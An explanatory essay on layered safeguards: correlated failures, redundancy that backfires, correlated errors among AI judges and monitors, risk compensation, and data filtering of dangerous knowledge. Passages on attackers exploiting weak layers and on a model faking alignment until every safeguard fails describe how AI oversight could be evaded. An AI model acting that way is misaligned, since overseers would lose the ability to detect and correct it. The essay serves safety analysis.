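A safeguard can break long before anyone needs it, and staff may not find out until they test it or an accident begins. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, show how to estimate how much of the time it will be out of action. Just after a successful test, the chance that it is broken is close to zero. The chance then rises steadily until the next test, when it roughly equals the failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. The average is half of that:

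average unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

A shutoff valve that fails once in 50 years, and that staff test every year, is out of action about 1/50 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1/100 of the time. If they test it only every ten years, the figure rises to about 1 in 10. With no change in design, three such valves would then fail together roughly once in 1,000 demands instead of once in a million.

The timing of tests can make safeguards fail together. If staff test all three valves on the same day, all three are at their least reliable just before the next test. With yearly tests, the chance that all are broken at a random moment is then about 2 in a million, double the result of multiplying each valve's average chance of being broken. Testing them at evenly spaced times would reduce the chance to about 0.7 in a million.

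Frequent testing is hard to sustain because it usually finds nothing. One component in Lundteigen and Rausand's examples fails twice in a million hours, so on average it would pass about 56 yearly tests before failing one. A manager who cancelled the tests would probably see no ill effects for decades.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the wider pattern in a 1997 paper, "Risk Management in a Dynamic Society". When an organization has several defenses, breaching one saves money or effort immediately but has no immediate visible effect, because the others still work. Each manager may make a cut that would be safe if the other defenses were intact, without knowing that other managers have also made cuts. Rasmussen concluded that such defenses tend to degrade over time under cost pressure. The disabled safeguards at Bhopal fit this account. They used different equipment,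 but the same management was responsible for all of them, so an analyst who looked only for shared pipes and power supplies would have missed an important common cause.

New attacks and new models can make an AI filter less effective even if its code stays the same. The formula above assumes a constant failure rate, so it cannot show how quickly this happens, but the remedy is still frequent testing.

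### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make failures independent through N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer most of them give. If the teams make unrelated mistakes, the majority will rarely be wrong.

Knight and Leveson tested this in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could consult textbooks but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

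Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened in only about 126 tests. In two tests, eight programs failed.

The students made mistakes in similar places. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and programs from the two universities had faults in common.

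Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond the one small program they had studied. They accepted that voting could still help, though less than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about their work.

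It is hard to test whether very reliable programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. Layered safeguards present the same difficulty. Confirming that three safeguards fail together no more than once in a million times would take about 3 million trials of the whole combination, so testing each one separately would no longer save any trials.

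#### The experiment repeated with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined different agents, models and programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle running through three points when they needed the smallest circle enclosing them. Even among pairs of programs written in different languages, more than half of the pairs in which both programs failed at least once failed on exactly the same inputs.

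Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible with independent failures. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the share was below 30%. Using different models therefore made failures somewhat more independent, but much less than developers would need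 to estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates.

### How an extra layer can add danger

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that an extra safeguard can cause accidents, a possibility the arithmetic so far leaves out. In some systems, such as nuclear plants, the parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee, and trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Each safety device adds parts and connections, and so more ways for the parts to interact unexpectedly.

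The builders of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, for example, added metal plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Oscar Delaney applies similar reasoning to AI and computer security. More layers make the defenses harder to understand as a whole, and each one gives attackers another target. For instance, if the software company installed a monitor that stores everything the maintenance agent reads, it would have a second copy of its customers' records to protect.

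"The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004), a paper by the political scientist Scott Sagan on guarding nuclear sites, describes three ways redundancy can backfire.

- **Common-mode error.** An added component may itself bring down the whole system. With guards, the danger is an insider. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping thieves, raising their number from 10 to 50 raises the chance of having at least one traitor from about 1% to 5%.
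- **Social shirking.** People may work less carefully when they know that others are checking too. An engineer who approves an agent's commands might read them quickly because a filter has already passed them.
- **Overcompensation.** Managers who feel better protected may run the system in a riskier way.

An inspector can find a shared power supply on a wiring diagram, but can't find shirking that way. Sagan's examples also show why the beta-factor model can be too optimistic. It assumes that adding a safeguard doesn't weaken the others, but a second reviewer may make the first less careful.

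### Seven alignment techniques compared

Developers also hope to add up the protection they get from different ways of training a model. Dung and Mai, whose case for combining techniques depends on independence, examined whether seven of them would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven such conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the technique.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
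- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training on something harmful, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models apply their safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

For each technique, they reasoned from the published literature about whether each condition could defeat it.

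| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Training rewards answers that people rate highly | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers against written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 or 6 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty | 2 |
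| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 to 3 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the result | 2 to 4 |

The ranges cover cells that Dung and Mai left open and a few where their table and text disagree.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are the cheapest to add to today's models, but any of five conditions could make all three fail. A developer that combined them would still have little protection if, for example, its model had learned to fake good behavior. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of these weaknesses, but they would cost so much or limit performance so much that companies would be reluctant to use them.

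Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. The combination would leave only the danger that safety training carries over badly to new situations, which affects every technique except Scientist AI. But Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate in a highly capable general system, and it is uncertain whether the two techniques would work together.

The comparison rests on the researchers' judgment, and they call it exploratory. It covers only methods of building and training models, not monitoring or access controls, which may fail for other reasons. Two techniques that share a failure condition each have a real chance of failing when it holds, but they need not fail together, so the counts do not provide a value for beta. The counts are more useful for choosing what to study next. Dung and Mai would often prefer a less reliable technique with unusual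 weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Experiments on existing models give firmer evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

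*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for how often accurate models would agree by chance. Goel and colleagues worry that developers will rely more on AI to check AI as mistakes become harder for people to spot, just as the checkers become more alike. They too tested only multiple-choice questions and did not establish why the errors converge. They also mention that researchers had proposed unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, as a safeguard to complement training models to refuse requests. Later work found that the two functioned similarly.

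Multiple-choice tests are some distance from safety monitoring. Closer evidence comes from studies of AI judges, which are models that assess other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 questions, when independence would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

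effective number = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means that the judges always err together. The average was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Kohli could not have raised that number above about 2.6 by adding more similar judges.

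Newer and better judges shared even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT, Claude and Grok models that were each 91% to 93% accurate at telling better answers from worse ones. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected if they erred independently. The correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download) was only 0.07. But changing the type of judge may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge and finds that the two tend to err in the same places.

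The company could use such correlations to choose a second monitor for its maintenance agent. Suppose its current monitor misses 10 in 100 harmful commands. The chance that both monitors miss a harmful command is the product of their miss rates, plus an amount that grows with the correlation between their misses. The table uses the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, but only as an illustration, because they come from judging answers, which is a different task from spotting harmful commands.

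| Second monitor | Commands it misses alone | Error correlation with the first | Commands both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 10 in 100 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| Another leading model | 10 in 100 | 0.56 | 6 in 100 |
| A weaker, less similar model | 20 in 100 | 0.07 | About 3 in 100 |

The weaker monitor gives better protection because it catches different mistakes. It works best if either monitor can block a command, since a stronger model then can't outvote it, but this also causes more false alarms. Under majority voting, weaker judges can lower accuracy. In one of the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy, while a panel of eleven that included smaller models reached 91.5%.

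A safeguard that does not use a language model may be even more independent. A rule in ordinary code that blocks every deletion does not process bug reports, so it cannot fail by misinterpreting one. It could still share a server, an administrator or a password with the AI monitors, so the company would have to check for those common causes of failure too.

### Attackers who look for the gaps

Some AI safeguards face opponents who study them, whereas equipment failures are usually accidental. Delaney argues that an intelligent adversary can test each layer and aim at its weakest point. A sufficiently capable one could get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, much as a government's hackers could get past ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs. One very secure layer would then be worth more than many mediocre ones. This objection matters because Delaney expects the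 adversary in the most serious cases to be a powerful state or a superhuman AI.

Past failure rates are also a poor guide against such an opponent, and researchers have already defeated layered AI filters in tests.

Delaney also gives much of the reply. Layers that fail for different reasons remain useful even if each is unlikely to stop an attacker, because the attacker must beat all of them and may set off an alarm at any one. Someone who tricks the maintenance agent into trying to delete records still needs permission to delete them, and would need another way in to destroy a backup held under a separate account.

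Noticing failed attempts can matter more than the strength of any single layer. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, and the attacker can keep trying indefinitely. If nobody is watching, the attacker will eventually succeed. But if each failed attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of leading staff to shut the attacker out for good, the chance that the attacker gets through before then is about 1 in 11. Adding an independent layer that stops nine in ten of the attacks that would have got through lowers that chance to about 1 in 100.

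Alarms from failed attacks help only if staff act on them and the attacker cannot return under another name or rehearse where nobody is watching. An AI system that was itself the attacker might give no warning. If it had learned to pretend that it shared its developers' goals, it could behave well until it expected every safeguard to fail, leaving the developers no failed attempts to investigate.

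## Whether safeguards lead people to take more risk

A safeguard can work as intended and still prevent less harm than its designers expected, because people may take more risk once they have it. Sagan counted this among the ways extra guards can backfire at nuclear sites. Researchers have studied this effect, called risk compensation, mostly in drivers and cyclists. The permission argument holds only if companies respond similarly when they decide what to release and how widely.

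### How much of the protection people give back

*An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) lists everyday examples of people taking more risk when they have safeguards: they drive faster in cars with extra protection, leave childproof caps off medicine bottles, and watch infants less closely in bath seats meant to prevent drowning. Researchers disagree about how much of the added safety these habits offset.

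When people respond to a safeguard by taking more risk, they may cancel some of its protection (partial compensation) or all of it (full offset). The best-known claim of full offset concerns the seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other features that the US government made compulsory in the 1960s. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that these rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found that deaths had not fallen at all. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) summarizes the claim as extra deaths outside cars offsetting the lives saved inside them.

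In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde (1982) proposed that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk, the amount of risk people are willing to accept. In this theory, if a new device makes driving safer, people drive less carefully until the risk returns to its old level. Only a measure that changes the target, such as a bonus for driving without accidents, would have a lasting effect.

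The predictions differ for a device that would prevent 50 of every 100 deaths if nobody changed their behavior.

| Hypothesis | Deaths after the device arrives |
|---|---|
| No compensation | 50 |
| Partial compensation | Between 50 and 100 |
| Full offset | About 100, perhaps with different victims |
| Risk homeostasis | About 100 in the long run, for this device and any other, unless the target changes |

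In the debate *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, by Wilde, Robertson and Pless, Wilde points to countries that switched from driving on the left to the right. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that when Sweden switched in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then recovered, and deaths were back at their old level within two years. This is good evidence that people respond to danger they can sense, but weak evidence about safety devices, because switching sides gave nobody lasting protection.

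In *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, Adams considers Wilde's theory plausible but untestable, since nobody can measure people's target level of risk. If accidents fall after a new safety device is introduced, a supporter of the theory can always reply that the target must have fallen too.

### When growth in use cancels a safeguard

Compensation can take the form of doing the same thing less carefully or of doing more of it. Total harm, as the maintenance agent's growing workload showed, depends on both, and also on how severe each accident is:

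expected harm = number of tasks × chance of harm per task × severity of harm

Suppose a safeguard makes the maintenance agent a fifth as likely to cause harm on each task. If the company then gives the agent five times as many tasks, the gain is cancelled, provided that accidents are no more severe. If the company also connects the agent to a second database, so that each accident destroys twice as many records, 2.5 times as many tasks are enough to cancel the gain. In general, the gain is cancelled when growth in use multiplied by growth in severity equals the factor by which the safeguard reduces the chance of harm.

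*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the number of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If the new users gave it similar work in similar amounts, harm per task would have had to halve within weeks to keep total harm constant. Anthropic later reported that the proportion of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

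Such growth in use counts as risk compensation only if the safeguards caused it. People also adopt agents because they have become more capable or cheaper. If that explains the growth, use would have grown anyway, and total harm would have been higher without the safeguards.

### Evidence from roads and racetracks

Later researchers mostly found less compensation than Peltzman had. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none.

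#### Seat belts

Pedestrian deaths can be used to test for compensation because a driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die as more drivers buckle up. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for this pattern among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. Nearly every state adopted a seat belt law in that period, but not all at the same time.

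Some earlier studies had found that deaths rose with seat belt use. Cohen and Einav suspected this was because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so they looked only at changes in belt use that resulted from new seat belt laws. Each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars.

Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising seat belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, whereas the federal government expected 5,536. If their estimate was right, the government's was about two to four times too high, even though drivers showed no clear sign of driving less carefully when they wore belts.

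Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among car occupants by 5% to 9%, and the main results again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. Some alternative calculations were consistent with drivers taking more risk. For example, when the researchers weighted states by population, three of four versions linked the tightening of an existing law to more deaths outside cars. Drivers may therefore compensate slightly, but not nearly enough to cancel out the laws' benefit.

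#### Anti-lock brakes

The strongest evidence that extra risk-taking can fully offset a safeguard's benefit comes from taxis in Munich. Anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, had performed well in tests. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports an experiment that randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without them, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. In accident records from 1981 to 1983, the two groups crashed about equally often, although in different kinds of accident. Researchers then studied the drivers' acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how well the brakes protected them in some conditions.

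This result fits Wilde's theory, but other explanations are possible. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, found that cars with anti-lock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often. TRL, a British transport research organization, found more accidents among older drivers whose cars had the brakes. TRL suggested that something about the brakes' design kept many drivers from benefiting, even if they understood how the brakes worked. Drivers who can't get the full benefit of the brakes may crash as often as before without taking any extra risk.

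#### Stock-car racing

Racing avoids many of the complications of ordinary traffic because the cars are similar and organizers enforce the use of safety equipment. Sobel and Nesbit analyzed races in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, from 1972 to 1993. Building Speed reports that they found that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving. If accidents also rose by 2%, injuries would still fall by about 8% (0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918). Accidents would have to rise by 11% to cancel the improvement. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel called this "a win-win situation" because fans enjoy crashes and fewer drivers would get hurt.

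*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) studied a period in NASCAR that included the introduction of the HANS device, a restraint that keeps a driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. It found strong evidence of more accidents on the track and greater risk to spectators and pit crews, according to the abstract quoted in Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009). The restraint protected the drivers, who decided how much risk to take, but not the people nearby.

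#### Bicycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. Eighteen did not support the idea, three gave mixed results and two supported it. The two supportive studies came from the same laboratory, and neither observed cyclists riding less carefully. In one, car drivers passed closer to a researcher when he wore a helmet, and the other measured risk-taking with a task in which people inflated a balloon on a computer screen.

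Ten of the studies suggested that helmeted cyclists behave more safely than others. Careful people may be more likely to buy a helmet, so this does not show that helmets make people careful. Only three studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and none supported risk compensation. One found that people used to helmets rode more slowly without one, while other cyclists rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues do not count this as compensation, because slowing down without a helmet is different from speeding up after putting one on.

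Opponents of helmet laws have cited risk compensation as a reason to reject or repeal them. If cyclists do not take more risks when they wear helmets, that argument can delay useful protection.

### When compensation appears

These findings are reasonably consistent with each other if people compensate for a protection only when they notice it, gain something by taking more risk, and are able to change their behavior.

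Racing drivers meet all three conditions. They know what protects them, can win by attempting a risky pass, and make such choices on every lap. Taxi drivers feel their brakes work, and many earn more by finishing trips sooner. A commuter notices a bicycle helmet but gains little by riding through a red light. However, this explanation was formed after the results were known, not drawn from an experiment that varied the conditions one at a time. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) pointed out that researchers knew little about which features of a safety measure cause drivers to adapt.

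Taking more risk can also stop bringing much benefit. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* compares racing with aviation. Driving slightly faster can win a race, but flying a passenger plane as recklessly as possible would save an airline very little time or money. Once flying was safe enough to be routine, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash per flight.

AI companies appear to meet the conditions too. They test their safeguards, can earn more by releasing a stronger model sooner, and decide for themselves how much access to give it. Unlike drivers, they have a further incentive to take risks, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

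### From drivers to organizations

Flood protection is a closer comparison to a company's situation than driving is, because it involves towns, builders and insurers making decisions under formal rules. Studies of drivers cannot show how a company will behave, since a company does not feel safe in the way a driver does.

The geographer Gilbert White argued in the 1940s that levees, the banks that hold back rivers, could encourage people to build on land that would still flood in an extreme year. Researchers now call this the levee effect. Under American flood insurance rules, it can happen without anybody acting carelessly. In areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, towns must restrict building, and most buyers with a mortgage must have flood insurance. If the government accredits a levee as able to hold back a flood of that size, it generally redraws the map so that these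 requirements no longer apply behind the levee, which permits more building there. After the Mississippi flood of 1993, for example, developers built heavily on land around St. Louis that had been under water.

The break-even rule also applies here. Suppose a river floods 100 homes once every 10 years, an average of 10 homes a year. A levee reduces the floods to one every 100 years, and builders then increase the number of homes to 2,000. The average doubles to 20 homes a year, and the damage happens all at once, in a disaster the town may struggle to recover from. With fewer than 1,000 homes, the levee would still have reduced the average damage.

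The levee analogy supports the idea that organizations can respond to a safeguard by allowing more risk in their rules, but it doesn't show how much they do so. Some of the land would have attracted builders even without a levee, and people value the homes built there. AI companies can also reverse a decision more easily than a town can move a suburb, because they can withdraw a model within hours if a filter fails, unless the model's weights are already public.

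### Models of how AI developers might respond

Economists have used mathematical models to work out when a developer would trade safety for capability. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single laboratory that chooses how capable a system to deploy after others have done some amount of safety work. The laboratory values a catastrophe at 0 and a world without its AI at more than 0. Greater capability raises both the value of success and the chance of catastrophe.

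One formula that fits these assumptions uses *S* for safety work and *C* for capability, and sets the value of a world without AI at 1:

expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + 1)

The exponential term is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The laboratory does best by choosing C = S − 1, or no AI at all when S is 1 or less. More safety work therefore leads it to deploy more capability. In the right-hand column below, capability beyond 3 brings no further benefit.

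| Safety work (S) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, no ceiling | Chance with a ceiling at C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 38% | 90% |

In this model, safety work at first makes a catastrophe more likely because it makes deployment worthwhile. The danger keeps growing unless there is a ceiling, in which case further safety work eventually reduces it, as happened in aviation. The permission argument assumes that assessors give safeguards too much credit, but even a company that judges its safeguards correctly, as the laboratory here does, could choose more risk because it expects a larger benefit. The essay leaves open whether the effect is large or small for AI.

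#### Competition between developers

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe added competition in a 2022 working paper, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains. In their safety-performance model, each company chooses between a safer system and a more capable one. A breakthrough in safety research lets a company make its system safer without reducing performance. But a company that wants to beat its rivals can instead use the breakthrough to build a more capable system at the same risk. If its rivals do the same, competition can erase the whole benefit.

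The effect of a safety breakthrough depends on where the companies start. If they are already pushing performance as far as they practically can, they have no reason to trade the added safety for more performance, so the breakthrough always reduces risk. Cautious companies hold performance down to limit the danger, and a small breakthrough may encourage them to raise it. The model therefore implies that safety research can help most when companies care least about safety. For cautious companies, only a large improvement is sure to reduce risk.

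Total risk can even end up higher than before the breakthrough, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for deciding who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this result highly unlikely in practice. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a related paper on rivalry between states, finds that compensation weakens or reverses safety gains when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Safer designs may then lead them to start.

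More recent theory also links safety to racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if that risk is low, but a high risk rules racing out.

Experiments with people provide evidence that competition matters, but not that safeguards in particular do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. Those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. However, they were playing a game and didn't have to answer to a board, regulator or customers.

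Regulation could limit risk compensation, depending on whom it covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt its system for particular uses. In this model, weak rules for the specialists alone can reduce safety. Suitable standards for both can leave everyone better off than no regulation, because each side can count on the other to do its share of the safety work.

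### What users of AI agents do

Anthropic's study of Claude Code measured how people's supervision of agents changes with experience. By default, a user must approve each action, but users can tell the agent to proceed without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong.

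That may be reasonable for editing code, which a programmer can test and restore. It would be riskier for the maintenance agent, since interrupting it cannot bring back customer records it has already deleted. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, in which case the extra interruptions are not evidence of closer supervision.

Other results suggest that at least some of the trust is justified. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But an agent could succeed at a task and still be unsafe, for example by repairing a program correctly but exposing a password while doing so.

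To tell risk compensation from justified trust, researchers would need to know, among other things not included in these figures, whether users relax their supervision when the product gains a new safeguard. The gradual change with experience that Anthropic found could instead reflect growing skill, or users changing a default setting they find inconvenient. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent before reaching 750 sessions, leaving a more satisfied group.

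If the share of sessions without prior approval doubles, harm from those sessions stays level only if each becomes half as dangerous. Anthropic did not publish accident rates by experience or type of approval, so nobody outside the company can check whether harm has stayed level.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. It found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and it classified 0.8% as irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous, and approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, but people were still least involved where an agent's work was hardest to follow. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of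 human involvement may be lower.

### The missing evidence about AI companies

There is no direct evidence that AI companies take more risk because of their safeguards. None of the studies above compares what a company released, or how much access it gave its models, before and after a safeguard improved. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback, by making models more reliable, may have made laboratories comfortable releasing more capable systems. This is plausible, but the essay presents it only as a possibility.

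The companies' release rules do not show whether safeguards lead them to take more risk. A company that releases a model only when its filters pass is adjusting its risk to its protection, as the theory of risk compensation predicts, but a responsible company would do the same. The difference is whether total harm rises, and outsiders can rarely judge that because they rarely know what the company would have released without the filters.

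A company could make it easier to judge whether a safeguard led it to take more risk by recording its plans before testing the safeguard, including how many people would use the model and what the model could access. If the test then led to a wider release, assessors could apply the break-even rule to the change. To check whether users take more risk, a company could give the safeguard to a randomly chosen group first, as the Munich researchers did with brakes, and compare how closely each group supervises the model and how many accidents each has.

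## What removing the hazard would mean for AI agents

Critics who want AI companies to remove hazards instead of guarding against them need to say what that would involve. An agent's hazard can lie in its capability, its propensity or its exposure, and developers have tried to reduce all three. Some researchers would go further and avoid building autonomous agents. These options roughly correspond to Kletz's four methods for chemical plants (minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify), but AI developers often find it harder than plant designers do to check that the hazard is gone.

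### Capability: leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge collection of text. If developers remove text on a dangerous subject beforehand, the model may never learn that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology related to biological weapons.

The researchers trained several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns). They used a word list to flag documents containing at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A gentler version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

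The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology. Their performance on tests of other subjects did not drop overall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, whereas methods that suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within several hundred steps.

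This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them. But the retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining suitable text to be a bigger obstacle than computing time. The research project that produced their retraining data spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

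Filtering does not help if somebody supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An agent that searches the web can find such passages itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool, so the model would add little. An agent that found and combined hundreds of papers might add more.

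Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, did stop models from using the abstracts, but no combination of methods withstood retraining and supplied passages used together. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend filtering as one layer among several, although it removes knowledge that most other safeguards only block.

A developer could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database and let models consult it only when working for trusted users. Anthropic has studied a method that confines such knowledge to modules of a model that the developer can switch off. Either approach makes part of the model's capability depend on access, which the developer can withdraw, but somebody then has to guard the database or the switch.

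#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering achieved less on a much larger model. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found the model's hacking skill grew as training continued. The company traced the skill to security material in the model's general training text and practice tasks, removed that material from both, and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

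Moonshot then compared versions on an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the new model's improvement in hacking over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). These scores don't show how much of the lost skill could return with retraining.

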